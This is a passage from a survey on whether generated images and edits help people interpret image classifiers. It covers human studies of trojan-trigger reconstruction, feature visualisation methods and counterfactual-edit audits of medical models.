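| All nine together | Some | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The best result, 49%, came from showing people all nine kinds of image. The best single method reached 47%, and the difference is too small to mean much.

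The results behind these averages varied widely by trigger. For each of the eight patch and natural triggers, at least 69% of people who saw the best method's images identified the trigger. But someone looking for an unknown flaw can't tell in advance which method will work best, and extra images can distract. Among people who saw only the fine-tuned generator's images, 86% identified the doughnut trigger, compared with 45% of those who saw all nine kinds of images.

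People did no better than guessing with Fourier images, although Olah-style images had helped people considerably in Borowski's experiments. One likely reason is that an image for the "cicada" output mostly shows cicada features, and the fork is a minor addition. Tagade and Rumbelow later noticed this problem in their own method, where maximising the class output tended to hide the trojan behind features the network had learned naturally. The software may also have contributed, since Casper and colleagues used existing code whose search sometimes failed and returned a plain grey image.

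With the CPPN, images of inner neurons helped less than images of the class output (24% against 37%). The team suggest that the network recognises a trigger through many neurons together, so images of single neurons mostly show irrelevant features. With Fourier images, neither kind helped, and there was no difference between them.

No method reliably revealed the style triggers. Several methods search for a patch to paste into a photograph, which suits an emoji better than a texture. That can't be the whole explanation, because the feature visualisations fill the entire picture and failed too.

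TABOR is an apparent exception, with 27% on style triggers and 45% on the jellybean texture, but its images looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that viewers, who had to choose an option, picked the right one because the noise happened to resemble it more than the others. Conversely, nobody who saw the fine-tuned generator's images for the same trigger chose jellybeans, which is much worse than guessing. The real baseline for each trigger may therefore be well above or below 12.5%, and the study had no group that answered without images or with images made for a different trojan, which would have helped measure it.

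### Is the generator responsible?

The closest comparison is between the adversarial patch method, which adjusts pixels, and the method that alters a generator's latents. Both look for a patch that causes the wrong label in many photographs. Using the generator raised accuracy from 30% to 47%. Nearly all of the gain came from natural triggers, where accuracy rose from 25% to 80%. The two methods were about equal on patch triggers.

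This pattern makes sense if a generator helps mainly with things it has learned to draw. The generator, BigGAN, was trained on ImageNet. The team chose natural triggers that have no ImageNet class of their own, but forks, for example, often appear in ImageNet's pictures of food. Emoji would have been much rarer in the training images.

However, the CPPN images of class outputs also did well, although they use no trained generator. They were the best of all for patch triggers, and 97% of people who saw them identified the smiley emoji, compared with 62% for the altered latents. Their overall average was 10 points lower than the altered latents' average, but this gap comes entirely from the sandwich and doughnut triggers. Without those two, the CPPN images averaged 42% and the altered latents 41%. Twelve triggers are too few to show that generators are better in general.

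The CPPN images also did far better than the Fourier images, although both methods visualised the same class outputs and neither used a generator. The way a search represents an image can therefore matter a lot, even when no part of that representation comes from photographs.

No group saw the photographs that the network most confidently labelled as, say, cicadas, though this is an obvious comparison. Some of these photographs might have shown forks, and finding them would take far less work than using any of the nine methods. They would not reveal the emoji, because ordinary photographs do not contain the patch. The team did test 16 tools that mark the important parts of a given photograph, using photographs that contained the patch triggers. Only one tool consistently marked the trigger better than a simple edge detector. But that test had no human participants, and it gives little evidence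 of how much people would learn from a set of natural exemplars.

### Can CLIP replace the participants?

The team also ran the test on CLIP, which compared the images with the eight options and divided its confidence among them. Its average confidence in the right answer was at most 21% for any method, while people chose the right answer up to 47% of the time. These figures measure slightly different things, because people had to choose one option.

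CLIP identified a few triggers well, assigning 95% confidence to the sandwich with one of the methods. But it never assigned more than 5% to the fork, which 98% of people recognised from the images made by altering latents. The Machine Interpretability Score, by contrast, predicts people's performance well when the reference images are photographs. Automatic judges may be less reliable for strange synthetic images, although CLIP dates from 2021 and a newer vision-language model could do better.

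In a small side experiment, the team asked one model to caption SNAFUE's natural images and ChatGPT to summarise what the captions had in common. The method worked when the images shared an obvious subject, such as cats, but it mostly missed shared colours and found no common theme in a set of images with stripes. The team judged that a person was clearly better at the task.

### The 2024 competition

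Casper's team then invited other researchers to beat the 49% record. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants had to supply ten images or captions for each of the 12 triggers, and the organisers tested these on 100 people. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the four main entries.

Yun's team won and set a new record with a fine-tuned BigGAN. Their method improves on the fine-tuned generator from 2023 in three ways:

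1. The objective penalises patches that resemble the target class. Otherwise the generator could produce the label "bullfrog" by drawing a bullfrog.
2. The method compares the trojaned network with a clean one. A trojan can make a network confuse the target class with classes that look like the trigger, and this gives a clue to the trigger's appearance.
3. The team trained the generator several times and kept the most effective patches.

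The 2023 version also used a generator and scored 42%, so the improvement probably came from these changes. The second change may not work for ordinary flaws. If a classifier learned a flaw from its training photographs, a second classifier trained on the same photographs would probably have it too, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

The entrants also knew the 12 triggers while developing their methods. Someone who knows that the answer is a fork may unintentionally prefer settings that produce fork-like images. The original team knew the triggers too in 2023, so neither set of results shows how well the methods would work for someone who doesn't know the answer.

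### FEUD: cleaning up a trigger with diffusion

The runner-up, FEUD, uses a diffusion model in an unusual way. The model takes no part in the search for the trigger, and only redraws the result. Moore and Shriver, two of its developers, describe three stages on their code page:

1. A search adjusts the pixels of a patch until it causes the wrong label, with a penalty for resembling typical pictures of the target class.
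2. A program based on CLIP writes a short description of the rough patch.
3. A diffusion model receives the patch and the description, and redraws the patch as a more realistic picture.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, gives the results for each trigger.

| Trigger | Main content of the description | People correct |
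|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Yellow object with a face | 82% |
| Clownfish | Clownfish in water | 92% |
| Green star | Green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Strawberry | Fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
| Jaguar style | Dog on grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant-skin style | Plate of food with bananas | 5% |
| Jellybean style | Dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
| Wood-grain style | Birds on a branch | 5% |
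| Fork | Fork on a plate | 85% |
| Apple | Hands holding a blue and green object | 3% |
| Sandwich | Hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Doughnut | Three doughnuts in a bag | 76% |

FEUD averaged about 45%, slightly below the best single method from 2023. The adversarial patch, which resembles FEUD's first stage, averaged 30%. Redrawing the patch may explain much of the difference, especially for the sandwich, where accuracy was 3% with the adversarial patch and 88% with FEUD. But FEUD's first stage also has extra penalties, and the two methods were tested with different participants.

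The failures show that if the description is wrong, the diffusion model may make the wrong object look convincing. The apple patch became hands holding a blue and green object, and only 3% of people chose the apple. The jaguar style should make the classifier label any image as a vizsla, a breed of dog. The description mentions a dog, so the patch probably still contained features of the target class despite the penalty. The third stage doesn't check whether the finished picture still sets off the trojan. Running the picture through the classifier would be a simple check, but a picture of a vizsla would pass it without revealing the trigger.

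FEUD's text description of the green star was accurate, but fewer than half the participants identified the star. The wrong options may have been too similar to the correct one, or the redrawn images may have been less clear than the text.

### Four secret triggers

The organisers had also planted four secret natural triggers, which entrants could use any means to find. The entrants made the guesses themselves, rather than crowdworkers, and had no list of options. They could also test an idea by running photographs through the network. The results therefore show what an expert can find with a method, which may be more than the images alone reveal to someone else.

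The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. They produced the wrong label only 18–40% of the time.

| Entry | What it produces | Triggers found | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | Images from a fine-tuned BigGAN | 4 | None |
| TextCAVs | Words | 4 | None |
| FEUD | Images redrawn by a diffusion model | 3 | Basket for carrot |
| Prototype Generation | Images made without a generator | 3 | Christmas tree for potted plant |
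| SNAFUE | Natural images | 1 | Barrel, white dog and boxing gloves |

Some of the wrong guesses are easy to understand. The carrot makes the network output "drum", and one wrong guess was a barrel, which looks like a drum. The potted plant makes it output "punching bag", and another wrong guess was boxing gloves, which the network might also associate with punching bags. In these cases the method may have found something the network had learned naturally about the target class.

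Prototype Generation, which uses a weak prior to keep invented content out of its images, came last of the four main entries in the crowdworker test, but Tagade and Rumbelow found three of the secret triggers with it. Its images may contain useful evidence that takes skill or patience to interpret, or the two researchers may have relied on follow-up tests. The competition did not measure how much time or extra checking each guess took.

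The method called TextCAVs found all four triggers without making any images. As the competition report explains, it converts CLIP's numerical summary of a word, such as "carrot", into a direction $v$ in the classifier's activations. If $h$ stands for the activations in a hidden layer and $a$ for the class output, the network's sensitivity to the word is

$$s = v \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial h}$$

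A large value means that adding a little more "carrot" to the activations would raise the output for "drum". The method calculates this value for many words, in both the trojaned network and a clean one, and lists the words whose values differ most between the two. A person can also type in new words and see their scores almost at once. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the four correct guesses as evidence that this interactive search is useful.

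Images therefore aren't necessary for finding natural triggers that have a simple name. They might have an advantage for a trigger that nobody would think to put on a list of words, but none of the secret triggers was like that. For each of the 12 known triggers, crowdworkers saw only a few words from TextCAVs, which came third behind the two entries that used image generators.

The competition's results for style triggers were also poor. The report suggests that current methods may not be able to show them clearly, or that the styles are too hard for crowdworkers to recognise in any image.

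### Later work on detecting trojans

No later study seems to have tested people on this benchmark. Researchers have continued to reconstruct triggers with generative models, but they mostly measure whether a computer can tell trojaned networks from clean ones.

One example is the method that Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) present in *DISTIL*. At each denoising step, the classifier steers a diffusion model towards an image that the network would assign to a suspected target class and away from another class. The gradient it follows is

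$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x} \log \frac{f(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)}{f(y_{\text{source}} \mid x)}$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$ given image $x$. Random noise added at every step discourages fragile patterns of the fooling-image kind. DISTIL then adds the finished image to other photographs and measures how far the predictions move. A large shift suggests a trojan.

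On six sets of image classifiers from the US programme's benchmark, DISTIL correctly sorted 78–85% of networks. K-Arm, which doesn't use a diffusion model, did better on three of the six sets, including one where it scored 91% to DISTIL's 83%. On the last set, DISTIL scored 80% and K-Arm 62%. Mirzaei and colleagues also show reconstructed triggers that look more like the real ones than other methods' noisy patterns do. But these scores don't measure whether anyone would recognise the trigger, because a computer can detect a trojan from a pattern that means nothing to a person.

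### From planted flaws to real ones

Planted trojans are probably easier to find than most real flaws. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that training a network to respond to a trigger tends to create an especially strong association. But strength is clearly not the only factor, because people found the natural triggers far more easily than the style triggers, which worked much more often. All 12 known triggers and the four secret ones were in the same network, so the ranking of methods could change with another design.

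Another advantage is that every method was given the label to investigate. Someone checking an ordinary classifier with 1,000 labels would not know which labels, if any, had a problem, and would not have a list of eight possible answers.

Researchers have used generators to look for flaws that nobody planted, but have not measured whether the pictures help people find them. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used a text-to-image model to produce many pictures of a known object and kept those that an ImageNet classifier got wrong. They used a captioning model to describe these pictures, then generated more pictures from the descriptions to see whether a particular description led to unusually many errors. The same failures occurred with pictures from other generators and with real images found through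 Google, so they were not just artefacts of one generator.

In 2025, Li and colleagues applied their agent SAIA, which tests its hypotheses with generated images, to two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. SAIA found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8 relies on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians. The agent proposed and tested these explanations itself, so a person only had to read the conclusion.

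Casper's team also tried SNAFUE on a smaller network without planted trojans, using 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse. For example, adding a picture of a cat to a photograph of an envelope can make the network classify it as a carton, and adding a young child to a photograph of a tandem bicycle can make the network classify it as a tricycle. For each pair, the team kept the natural image that worked best, and about 19% of these caused the intended mistake at least half the time. The method rarely worked for unrelated classes. Of 1,000 natural images chosen to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one worked at least half the time.

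Some of SNAFUE's results were also hard to interpret. One set of images made the network mistake a redbone, a breed of dog, for a vizsla. Several of the images showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and the team could not tell from looking at them which of these caused the mistake.

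## Can people say what feature a synthetic image shows?

Naming what is in a picture, as Casper's team could with the redbone images, is different from knowing what the network responds to. Many studies of synthetic images don't separate the two. Researchers ask people to recognise what is in a picture, describe the feature a unit responds to, or say which picture they prefer, and tend to report all three as evidence that the pictures are interpretable.

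In an example from Pennisi and colleagues, DiffExplainer's images for one classifier's "padlock" output show a pattern of wood and no padlock. Someone who writes "wood" has recognised the picture, but that doesn't establish that the output responds to wood. One way to find out is to run photographs of plain wooden doors through the classifier. If asked to choose the better picture for "padlock", the same person might well prefer one with a padlock in it, even if it activated the output less.

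A picture can also activate a unit strongly without being recognisable, as with the generated images for monkeys' face neurons.

### Descriptions scored against a class name

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which matches reference photographs and doesn't use a generator, on 58 volunteers. The study had three tasks:

1. Participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well an image reflected it.
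2. They saw crops of real photographs that strongly activate a hidden unit, and rated how well a visualisation of the unit matched them.
3. They saw an image with no other information and described it in a word or a short phrase.

Only the third task required a description. It covered nine class outputs and no hidden units. For each class, one group saw VITAL's image, another saw MACO's, and a third saw an image from DeepInversion, which also matches statistics of the network's features. None of the comparison methods in the study used a generator.

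A text encoder scored how close each description was in meaning to the hidden class name. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. About 95% of scores were above roughly 0.5 for VITAL and 0.25 for the others. VITAL has a clear advantage, but its size is hard to interpret because the team do not report how similar a description is to the wrong class name.

The bigger limitation is that the class name counts as the right answer, so the task measures whether participants recognize the class. A participant who wrote "wood" for a padlock image would score badly even if wood was what the output responded to.

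VITAL's search also makes recognition likely, because its references for a class output are 50 random photographs of that class. In supplementary experiments, the Görgün team added 20 photographs from outside the class to these references. The classifier still gave 99.9% of the resulting images the intended label, but CLIP, which had no part in making the images, recognised the class in only 47% of them, down from 67%. The classifier was the same in both cases, so much of what makes the images recognisable seems to come from the photographs.

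The team also tried weighting the activations by their relevance to a class output, which VITAL normally does only for hidden units. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the new image suggested that the classifier relies only on the cap and its colour, whereas people usually expect a mushroom to have a stem too. The team describe this as a trade-off between making the image easy to interpret and staying faithful to how the model reasons. Scoring descriptions against class names will favour the image with the stem.

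### Matching pictures to real images

VITAL's second task does not use class names. Participants compared synthetic images for hidden units with real crops, and VITAL received far more high ratings than MACO, the only other method in this task. However, VITAL optimizes its images for hidden units to match crops of this kind. The ratings therefore show that people can see this match, but they are weak evidence that people learned what the unit responds to.

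In a separate measurement that did not depend on anyone's judgement, the team compared how strongly 90 hidden units responded to the synthetic images and to the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. When a synthetic image was paired at random with one of these photographs, the synthetic image activated the unit more about 56% of the time for VITAL, compared with 31% for Olah's method and 26% for MACO. VITAL's images therefore contain something the units respond to, although the measurement cannot show which part of the image it is.

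Görgün's team also ran a multiple-choice study with 42 people, following the protocol of Zimmermann's and Fel's teams. The study covered four class outputs and nine hidden units of a ResNet-50. Participants rated their confidence, up to a maximum of 3.

| Method | Correct, class outputs | Confidence | Correct, hidden units | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.2% | 2.43 |
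| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% | 2.51 | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| Olah's method | 90.5% | 2.45 | 87.3% | 2.05 |

The differences are small in absolute terms, and participants did so well that the test could hardly separate the methods. The percentages for class outputs are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would mean three wrong answers for MACO and none for VITAL. People shown Olah-style images scored 87% even on hidden units, compared with about 67% in the original occlusion study, so these questions were probably easier. The team report no results for people who saw photographs or no images.

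Carnemolla and colleagues used a matching task to compare images from two diffusion methods, DEXTER and DiffExplainer. They recruited 100 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 15 images generated for hidden units of an ImageNet classifier. Next to each image was a real photograph with a heatmap, whose red area marked where the unit was active. Participants were asked how the red area resembled the generated image, and could choose shape, colour, texture, material, meaning, context, several of these, or none.

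Carnemolla and colleagues found that people reported more conceptual similarity, such as in meaning and context, for DEXTER's images and more perceptual similarity, in shape, texture and colour, for DiffExplainer's. They describe these results as preferences, which is a little misleading because the question did not ask which image was better. People also answered "none" less often for DEXTER.

The two sets of answers differed significantly ($\chi^2 = 15.36$, $p = 0.032$), and "none" and the conceptual answers contributed most to the difference. These figures are consistent with a test across all eight answer categories, which can show that the patterns differ but not that one method is better. Such a test also normally assumes that the answers are independent, but each person gave several, so the evidence may be weaker than the $p$-value implies.

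The way the two methods work could explain much of this result. For hidden units, DEXTER searched for a single word to complete "a picture of a", so Stable Diffusion usually produced a recognisable thing. DiffExplainer's soft prompts often produced images that look like abstract patterns. People would probably find more meaning in DEXTER's images even if they had been made for the wrong units. The study did not include images made for the wrong units as a control, and participants did not have to name the feature or predict the unit's response to a new photograph.

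### Preferences and ratings

The same participants rated four of DEXTER's text reports about two classifiers that sort faces into ages 20–29 and 50–59. One classifier was trained on balanced data, and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. Average ratings for the four reports ranged from 3.88 to 4.20 out of 5 and averaged 4.01 overall.

These ratings are weak evidence of whether the reports would inform someone who did not already know the answer. Participants learned from the question whether the training data had a gender bias, then judged whether the report correctly identified its presence or absence. The highest-rated report, for the younger group in the biased data, discussed skin tone and idealised facial features before mentioning a "slight focus" on men. Participants may have given it credit for mentioning the bias at all. A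 stricter test would hide the training data and ask people to work out from the report which classifier was biased.

Augustin and colleagues also ran a human study of DiG-IN, but it tested the method's counterfactual edits rather than its neuron visualisations. A counterfactual edit changes a photograph so that a classifier assigns it to a different class. Thirty unpaid volunteers compared DiG-IN's edits with those of an earlier diffusion method by some of the same researchers. The team drew 30 cases at random from more than 3,000, leaving out any in which either method had failed to make the classifier confident in the new class. Participants also saw the original photograph and four training photographs of the new class.

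| Participants' judgement of the edited image | DiG-IN | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| It is realistic | 76.0% | 40.4% |
| It shows meaningful features of the new class | 81.3% | 63.7% |
| It mainly changes the object | 89.1% | 73.8% |
| It is the better of the two | 59.5% | 18.1% |

In the remaining 22.5% of comparisons, people rated the two edits as equally good. DiG-IN's advantage in realism is large, but nobody had to say what the classifier relied on. People could answer even the question about meaningful features from knowing what a fox or a mosque looks like, without knowing that a classifier was involved.

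Pennisi and colleagues also cite a user study in support of DiffExplainer. They conclude that its realistic images help people tell spurious features from genuine ones better than the more artificial "feature attack" images used in Salient ImageNet.

### A clear name for the wrong feature

The fiddler crab neuron, which responds to sand, shows how people could agree on a name and still be wrong.

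Suppose someone who doesn't know about the sand uses DiG-IN to generate a picture from scratch. The search starts from an object in the neuron's top photographs, which could well be a crab, because pictures of crabs tend to have sand in them. The search would raise the activation further, perhaps by adding sand, but nothing in the objective would remove the crab. The result could be a sharp picture of a crab on a beach. Ten viewers might all confidently write "crab", although the texture of the sand alone would activate the neuron.

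This example is hypothetical, but something like it could happen because a diffusion model learns from photographs of whole scenes and tends to fill in the rest of a scene. As the experiment by Zhou's team suggests, the picture can contain plenty that isn't needed to activate the unit, and viewers may notice this first.

A name can also be correct but incomplete. Görgün and colleagues found a channel in a ResNet-50 that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and another that responds to mattresses and race cars. They grouped the photographs that activate each channel and made a separate image for each group. Someone who saw only the burrito image would describe it correctly but wouldn't expect the channel to respond to a dog. Names can also be too broad. "Red sand" fits two of the neurons that Augustin's team visualised, but one seems to prefer piles of it and the other larger chunks.

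If a unit responded to sand and its picture showed a crab on a beach, people might wrongly conclude that it responded to crabs. Most of the studies above could not have detected this mistake. The table shows what would probably happen in each study.

| Test | Could it expose the mistake? |
|---|---|
| VITAL, free description | No, because "crab" is close to the class name "fiddler crab" |
| VITAL, comparison with real crops | Partly, because crops of bare sand would not match a whole crab |
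| VITAL, multiple choice | Only if the options separated crabs from sand |
| DEXTER, comparison with heatmaps | Partly, because the red area would cover the sand |
| DEXTER, ratings of text reports | No, because participants judged the text against the known training data |
| DiG-IN, ratings of edits | No, because participants judged only the images |

The heatmap task is better at detecting a missing feature than an unnecessary one. If the generated picture showed a crab on a white plate, people could answer "none". But if it showed a crab on sand, they could truthfully report a similar texture or context, and their answer would not reveal that the crab was unnecessary. The reverse is true of the comparison with real crops, where a crab that is absent from all the crops would stand out. Of these two tasks, only the heatmap task used images from a diffusion model.

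### Putting a name to the test

To check a name for a feature, a person has to use it to predict something about images they have not seen. Carnemolla and colleagues did something similar without human participants. They took visual cues from DEXTER's reports on 30 ImageNet classes and added them to a plain prompt such as "a picture of a puck". They counted how many of 100 generated pictures the classifier assigned to the class. The average rose from 64.7 with the plain prompt to 81.1 with the cues, a gain of 16 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 25). Scores rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three.

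For "puck", adding ice hockey play and confrontations between players raised the score from 0 to 79, which suggests the classifier relies heavily on the setting. For "rifle", adding cues that included people in dark clothing lowered the score from 85 to 68, so the report had probably named an unhelpful cue. The test can therefore expose some false explanations.

However, part of the gain may come from images that show the object more clearly. The largest improvement was for "miniskirt", where adding the cue "women wearing miniskirts" raised the score from 19 to 100. That cue only repeated the object's name in the prompt and gave no new information about what the classifier relies on. Adding irrelevant phrases of the same length would have shown how much any extra detail helps. For the crab neuron, it would be useful to compare images of sand without a crab to images of a crab without sand.

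*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a small study in which people had to apply their own explanations of two sparse autoencoder features. In a model's representations of bird photographs, one feature responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. The 21 initial participants saw five natural exemplars for each feature, with scores marking where it was active, and wrote down what they thought the feature was. They then estimated the feature's activations as low, medium or high in a simulation task. Someone who had written "bird" for the branch feature would tend to give high scores in the wrong places.

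The task took 25 minutes on average for only two features, so testing hundreds of units this way would take a lot of participants' time. The study used only photographs, but the same design would work for generated images. Participants could see the image of the crab on the beach, write a name for the feature, and then estimate the neuron's response to photographs of empty beaches and of crabs on rocks. Their written answers would help explain any wrong predictions, which a forced-choice score alone cannot do.

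## Do generated edits show people what drives a classifier's decision?

A picture generated from scratch for the fiddler crab neuron may contain both sand and a crab, and a viewer can't tell which one matters. A counterfactual edit avoids this problem by altering a real photograph as little as possible to change the classifier's output. DiG-IN's edits targeted single neurons, and they removed the sand but left the crab almost unchanged. Most research on edits, however, concerns class outputs.

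To explain a classifier's decision, an edit has to make a change that people can see and describe. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the output, but it changes everything else too. An adversarial change alters the output through differences people can't see. Heatmaps, a more common kind of explanation, show where a classifier is sensitive but not what it responds to there. A bright spot on a cat's eye could mean that the size, colour or shape of the pupil matters. The painted squares in the occlusion task have the same limitation. An edit can avoid it by enlarging the pupil without changing its colour.

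### StylEx: a generator trained with the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, a method that trains a new generator for each classifier. An ordinary GAN may leave out small details that the classifier relies on. When the team trained a StyleGAN2 on retinal photographs without the classifier, it produced only healthy-looking retinas, so it could not show what a classifier of eye disease responds to.

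StylEx brings an already trained classifier $C$ into the generator's training:

1. An encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a latent code, and StylEx appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to the code.
2. Simple linear formulas turn this longer code into style coordinates, which are numbers that control the generator's layers.
3. The generator draws a picture $x'$ from the style coordinates.
4. The encoder and generator adjust their weights so that $x'$ looks real to a discriminator, resembles $x$, and gets the same output from the classifier.

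The last requirement is a penalty on the difference between the two outputs, measured by KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\,\big]$$

A generator that drew every retina as healthy would receive a large penalty on photographs of diseased ones, so the generator has to learn to draw the signs of disease that the classifier uses.

The team chose style coordinates because earlier work had found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible property. A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that affect the classifier's output. To explain the label "dog", it moves each coordinate up and down in photographs that the classifier does not label as dogs and records how much the "dog" score changes. It keeps the coordinate with the largest average effect. It then removes the photographs on which that coordinate had a large effect,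 which count as explained, and repeats the search on the rest, so the next coordinate tends to explain cases that the previous one did not.

People see the result as short animations in which one coordinate changes. For cats and dogs, the strongest coordinates changed the pupils, the mouth and the ears. For the retinal classifier, Lang and colleagues label the top two coordinates "exudates" and "cotton wool" on their project page, both known signs of disease.

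### What the StylEx user studies tested

In the first study, participants saw four animations. The two on the left showed the same coordinate changing, and participants had to pick which of the two on the right also showed it, so guessing would be right half the time. The team also tested how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped the classifier's decision on 1,000 images. The comparison method, by Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, uses an ordinary StyleGAN2 and picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the two labels.

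| Classifier | People correct, StylEx | People correct, Wu's method | Decisions flipped, StylEx | Decisions flipped, Wu's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96% | 78% | 83% | 14% |
| Perceived age | 98% | 85% | 94% | 17% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 92% | 91% | 91% | 15% |
| Cats or dogs | 93% | 65% | 25% | 1% |

The leaf results are the most informative. People recognised the edits from the two methods equally well, although one method's edits changed the classifier's decision six times as often. How easily people recognise an edit therefore indicates little about how much it affects the classifier's decision.

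In the second study, different participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. Every description of a coordinate shared at least one word for all but one of StylEx's coordinates, compared with fewer than half of the coordinates from Wu's method. The paper's main text does not include the number of participants in either study.

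Participants could do both tasks, matching the animations and writing descriptions such as "glasses", without knowing that a classifier existed. In the argument for StylEx, a computer measures that an edit changes the classifier's output, and people separately show that they can name what changed in the image. Together these explain the classifier only if the feature people name is the one that changed the output.

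### Edits against a grid of example images

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether people who see edits can work out what a classifier relies on. They created a set of artificial images, Two4Two, so that they would know the right answers. Each image shows an animal built from eight blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a "Stretchy" has it moved outwards. When an animal's legs are too close to the middle to tell which type it is, colour offers a clue, as Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. The blocks also tend to be rounder in Stretchies. Background colour and posture are unrelated to the type of animal.

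A classifier trained on biased data does not necessarily use the bias, so the team changed one property at a time and measured the effect. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of decisions, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. Colour changes moved the score in a consistent direction, but background changes did not.

The classifier was an invertible neural network, which can run backwards. Run forwards, it turns an image $x$ into a list of features $z = \varphi(x)$ and computes a score $w^\top z + b$. To make an edit, the method moves the features along $w$ and runs the network backwards:

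$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

This raises the score by exactly $\alpha\, w^\top w$. The classifier and the generator are the same network, so they can't be mismatched.

One group saw rows of these edits. Another saw a baseline, a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. A third saw "concepts", which are images with highlighted regions that the network treats as similar. The team recruited 240 people with academic degrees, trained them with videos, and kept 192 after removing those who had misunderstood the task. Participants judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would be right half the time.

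| Property | Relevant? | Correct with edits | Correct with grid | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100% | 86% | 46% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 82% | 59% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 90% | 93% | 32% |
| Background | No | 79% | 96% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 71% | 70% | 32% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between edits and the grid was not significant ($p = 0.44$). This is disappointing for a method that needs a special network, because anyone who can run a classifier can make the grid in minutes. The result resembles the earlier finding that natural exemplars help people at least as much as synthetic images do.

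However, the results differed between properties in ways the averages don't show. Edits did significantly better than the grid for legs and colour, and significantly worse for the background. The colour bias is hard to see in a grid because it is only a tendency, while many participants expected a relevant property to hold in every image. One person who saw the grid dismissed colour because there were blue animals of both types. An edit can avoid this problem by making the same animal redder as it becomes more of a Stretchy.

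The edits caused the background errors. Of the people who saw edits, 21 noticed that the background changed slightly, and 12 of them wrongly concluded that it was relevant to the classifier's decision. Sixt and colleagues confirmed the change by training a second network to measure each property in an image. Along a row of edits, the background shifted by 0.045 on average, about a tenth of the 0.440 shift in the animal's colour, which was relevant.

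The study's design may also have favoured the grid. The classifier used every property that differed between Peekies and Stretchies, so participants could succeed by noticing how the two animals differed. If the classifier had ignored one of these differences, the grid would still have shown it, whereas a good edit would not have changed it. The study's edits also changed the legs, colour and shape together, and changing one coordinate at a time, as StylEx does, might have made the task easier.

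### What clinicians saw in edited medical images

In medicine, often nobody knows in advance what a classifier has learned, and it may take an expert to name what an edit changed. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight tasks using photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. An ophthalmologist or a radiologist described what each edit changed, and a panel that also included engineers and social scientists discussed why the change might matter.

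Some edits showed textbook signs, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart. These served as a check that the method can find features known to be relevant. Others revealed probable flaws. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, and the same edit raised the predicted chance that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to sex. The exposure of an X-ray affected whether the classifier called it abnormal, possibly because hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients. (The paper's abstract links abnormality to underexposure and its results section to overexposure.)

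The panel's explanations are much less certain than its descriptions. In one edit, a higher collarbone lowered the predicted chance that a patient was Black. The panel considered two explanations, portable X-rays and curvature of the spine, but both would have led it to expect the opposite. A group of experts can usually think of some reason for a pattern. Lang and colleagues present their readings as hypotheses and make no causal claims. They also found edits that the experts could see clearly but could not describe or explain.

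In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) collected experts' readings more systematically. They studied five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless spots that resemble it, including two from smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained one GAN on ordinary photographs of skin and another on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Each GAN made two versions of an image, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, helps cancel out changes that the GAN makes to every image.

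Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier was involved or which version it classified as malignant. They judged which version looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they saw. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the team turned these descriptions into a list of options that the dermatologists could add to. The study used 192 original images, each edited for all five classifiers.

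For every classifier, the most common difference was the darkness of the spot. Darker spots were usually associated with "malignant", as they are for dermatologists. But the dermatologists also noted changes in the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots and a pink tint, and their effects varied between classifiers. The published version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), describes the reliance on skin texture and colour balance as undesirable.

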